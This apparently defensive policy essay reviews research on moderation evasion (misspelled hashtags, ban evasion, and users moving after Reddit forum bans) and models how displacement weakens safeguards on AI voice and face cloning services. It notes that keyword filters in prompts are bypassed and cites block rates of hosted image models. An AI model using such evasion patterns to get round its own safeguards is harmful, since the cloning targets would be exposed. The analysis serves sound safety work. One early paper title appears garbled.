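Instagram stopped returning search results for several tags that promoted eating disorders. *Thyghgapp*, a 2016 paper, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users then adopted misspelled versions of the tags, dozens of which still worked in searches. Posts with the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. This doesn't prove that the block made anyone worse, since the most distressed users may have been the quickest to adopt the new spellings.

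Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings became more common over time. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users going further by avoiding hashtags and other text clues altogether.

For developers, this is a reason not to rely on lists of forbidden words in prompts, and to check the finished picture as well.

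Bullies need coded language less than these communities did. People looking for others with the same disorder needed a public tag to find each other, but a pupil can already reach classmates through the class's group chat. In the Common Sense Media survey, teenagers who had shared AI sexual content, or knew someone who had, mentioned disappearing social media posts (55%), private group chats (48%) and direct messages (45%). Moderators who search public posts would miss much of this, which makes it more important to prevent the picture from being made.

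### Opening another account

Banned users can also come back under another name. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied this on Wikipedia, whose moderators keep records of people caught running several accounts. They found 32,661 pairs of accounts in which the same person opened one after moderators had banned the other. Keeping only the first pair from each group of linked accounts left 8,551, so the people in the data had come back nearly four times each on average, although a few very persistent users may account for much of that.

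The accounts of people who later returned had been active for a median of 18 days before the ban and had made 15 edits. Other banned accounts had lasted four hours and made three edits. People who have spent time on a site seem more likely to return than those who vandalise a page and leave. But moderators can link accounts more easily when they have a longer history to compare, so some of the quick vandals may have returned unnoticed.

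Niverthi and colleagues then trained software to recognise banned users who return, without using internet addresses. In 78% of comparisons, the software gave a banned account whose owner would return a higher risk score than one whose owner would not. It was better at matching a reported account to its owner's earlier one, nearly always ranking the right account first. Evaders often kept similar usernames, edited similar pages and wrote in a similar style.

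These results probably overstate how well the software works, because the data contains only evaders whom Wikipedia had caught. The paper cites a Reddit statistic that moderators there identify only 10% of evaders. It gives no figure for the share of banned people who return.

A cloning service can recognize a returning abuser more easily than Wikipedia can, because a customer who wants the same clone has to upload the same person's voice or face again. After closing an account for abuse, the service could keep an embedding of the cloned person's voice or face, if that person agrees, and refuse any upload that matches it. The list would contain only known targets, so it would be far shorter than a register of everyone who might need protection. But it wouldn't stop the offender from cloning the same person on another service.

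### Moving to another site

Reddit consists of thousands of forums that its users run. In June 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and soon afterward it closed a racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) compared 22,211 users of r/fatpeoplehate with the same number of people from related forums that stayed open. They matched the two groups on account age, number of posts and the scores other users had given their comments.

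After the ban, 21% of the first forum's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the matched users. For the second, racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Those who stayed used far fewer hateful words. On a hand-checked word list, the gap between them and the matched users shrank by 91% for the first forum and 81% for the second. Users set up replacement forums, but Reddit banned these or they died out within weeks. Hateful language did not rise significantly in the forums that displaced users moved to.

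Figures like these can overstate how much people changed, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* The earlier study counted what people had written inside the banned forums, so someone who used slurs only there would appear to have reformed when he had just lost the place where he used them. To avoid this problem, they counted only comments elsewhere on Reddit. They studied the site's June 2020 ban of about 2,000 forums, using a year of comments and 189,000 people who had written in the larger banned forums.

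Those people's use of slurs elsewhere fell by about 20%. They replied to each other more often in the week after the ban, but this didn't last, so there was no sign that the groups had re-formed on Reddit. The most active of them wrote 5% to 10% more comments than before. The 20% fall is the better estimate of how much people changed, but the larger fall also matters to the people they insulted, because the forum itself was gone. Both studies counted words from a list, so they would miss users who had switched to coded language.

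Researchers disagree about how many users the 2020 ban drove away. *The Great Ban* (2024) reports that 15.6% of the banned forums' core users abandoned Reddit, while Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that the banned forums' users were no more likely to leave than other users. Ordinary turnover may explain much of the difference. In 2015, 10% to 16% of the matched users also stopped posting, even though they hadn't lost a forum.

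*Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that people who stayed after the 2020 ban became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became much more toxic. A cloning service that closes an account after a complaint should therefore avoid telling the customer who complained, because a few customers may retaliate.

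None of the Reddit studies tracked individual users to other websites, though some users certainly moved. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) describes waves of users arriving at the rival site Voat after several Reddit bans. The first wave crashed Voat's servers. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cites research on The_Donald and Incels, two forums whose members set up their own websites. Both communities lost participants, but some of what remained became more extreme. The paper also notes that people who talk about a rival site haven't necessarily moved there.

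Niverthi and colleagues mention similar research on users banned from Twitter. Those who joined Gab, a smaller social network, posted more but lost their audience. The same may happen to people who re-upload likeness models elsewhere after Civitai's ban.

The comparison with cloning is weakest here, because someone who moves from Reddit to Voat loses most of the people he wanted to reach, while a pupil who switches cloning tools can still send the result to the same classmates. Displacement is therefore likely to undermine a cloning safeguard more than it undermined Reddit's bans, unless the second tool is harder to find, more expensive or less convincing.

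### How displacement changes the result

A simple calculation shows how much depends on displacement. Its inputs are illustrative guesses, not measurements:

harm prevented = c × b × (1 − m)

Here c is the share of offenders who use tools with a safeguard, b is the share of those the safeguard blocks, and m is the share of blocked offenders who move elsewhere and succeed. If c is 70%, b is 90% and m is 40%, the safeguard prevents 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.378, or about 38% of the harm. Only m varies in the table.

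| Blocked offenders who move elsewhere | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 80% | 13% |

There is little evidence for c. Thorn's figure for app-store downloads also happens to be 70%, but it is based on 24 people, and an app in a store may have no safeguard. The figure better indicates how many offenders Apple and Google could reach than how many a careful model developer could.

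In tests of hosted image services, the share of requests blocked (b) ranged from about 98% for OpenAI's filters on sexual videos of real people to 18% for Grok in Reuters' first round. At 18%, the safeguard would prevent about 8% of the harm instead of 38%.

The Reddit studies are the most relevant evidence on m, but we can't calculate a value for it from them. They show that people mostly didn't rebuild their forums on Reddit, and that some moved to other sites. The 21% of r/fatpeoplehate users who stopped posting on Reddit could include both people who lost interest and people who continued on Voat.

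The formula also assumes that people who move do as much harm as before. If h is the ratio of the harm they do after moving to the harm they did before, the last term becomes 1 − m × h. If movers do half as much harm, perhaps because the free tool they find makes poor clones, the 38% rises to 50%. If they do 50% more, it falls to 25%. The studies of The_Donald, Incels and Gab suggest that h can be above or below 1, since those groups lost participants or readers while some of their members became more extreme or more active.

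c and m are connected because a blocked offender can only move to a tool that has no safeguard. As more companies add safeguards, c rises and m should fall. With c at 95% and m at 20%, the safeguard would prevent 68% of the harm. One company acting alone would prevent much less, since its blocked customers can go to a competitor. Free models that run at home limit how far m can fall, but only people who know about them and can make them work can switch to them.

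### Impulsive and determined offenders

A single value of m also hides the difference between impulsive offenders, such as a bored pupil, and determined ones, such as a stalker. Suppose that 80 of every 100 offenders are impulsive and 20 are determined, and that after a refusal 20% of the impulsive group and 90% of the determined group would look for another tool. With c at 70% and b at 90%, the safeguard stops about 40 impulsive offenders and about one determined offender. That is 42% of the total, but determined offenders then make up 32% of those who remain, up from 20% of the original group.

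The motives in Thorn's survey fit the impulsive group fairly well. Someone who makes a fake nude because a friend dared him may lose interest if the first app refuses, and may later be glad that it did. One 17-year-old boy in Common Sense Media's research said that with "no hurdles" you can "just do it right there". For people like him, a check that takes a few minutes could matter more than its technical strength suggests. A pupil who wants revenge has a stronger motive, and may ask an older friend for help or spend an evening searching.

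Pupils also have more to lose if somebody traces the picture to them. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, 80% of students thought criminal penalties would be effective at preventing classmates from sharing sexual deepfakes, compared with 77% for expulsion, 75% for a call to the offender's parents, and only 45% for a short suspension. Offenders may think differently, but these opinions suggest that a service could deter some pupils by telling them, before they upload anything, that it can link each picture to an account.

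A stalker who already sends threats may not care about being identified. He may also have years of recordings of a former partner and no deadline, so he can try one tool after another. Refusals still have some value because each attempt leaves a record the police could use, but they probably won't stop him.

Fraudsters are also likely to move elsewhere, because they make money from the clones and can pay for better tools. However, they need many voices or faces, which makes them easier to notice.

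Dazhon Darien, who cloned his principal's voice, doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. He went to some trouble, as a determined offender would, but he used a paid account on an ordinary commercial website.
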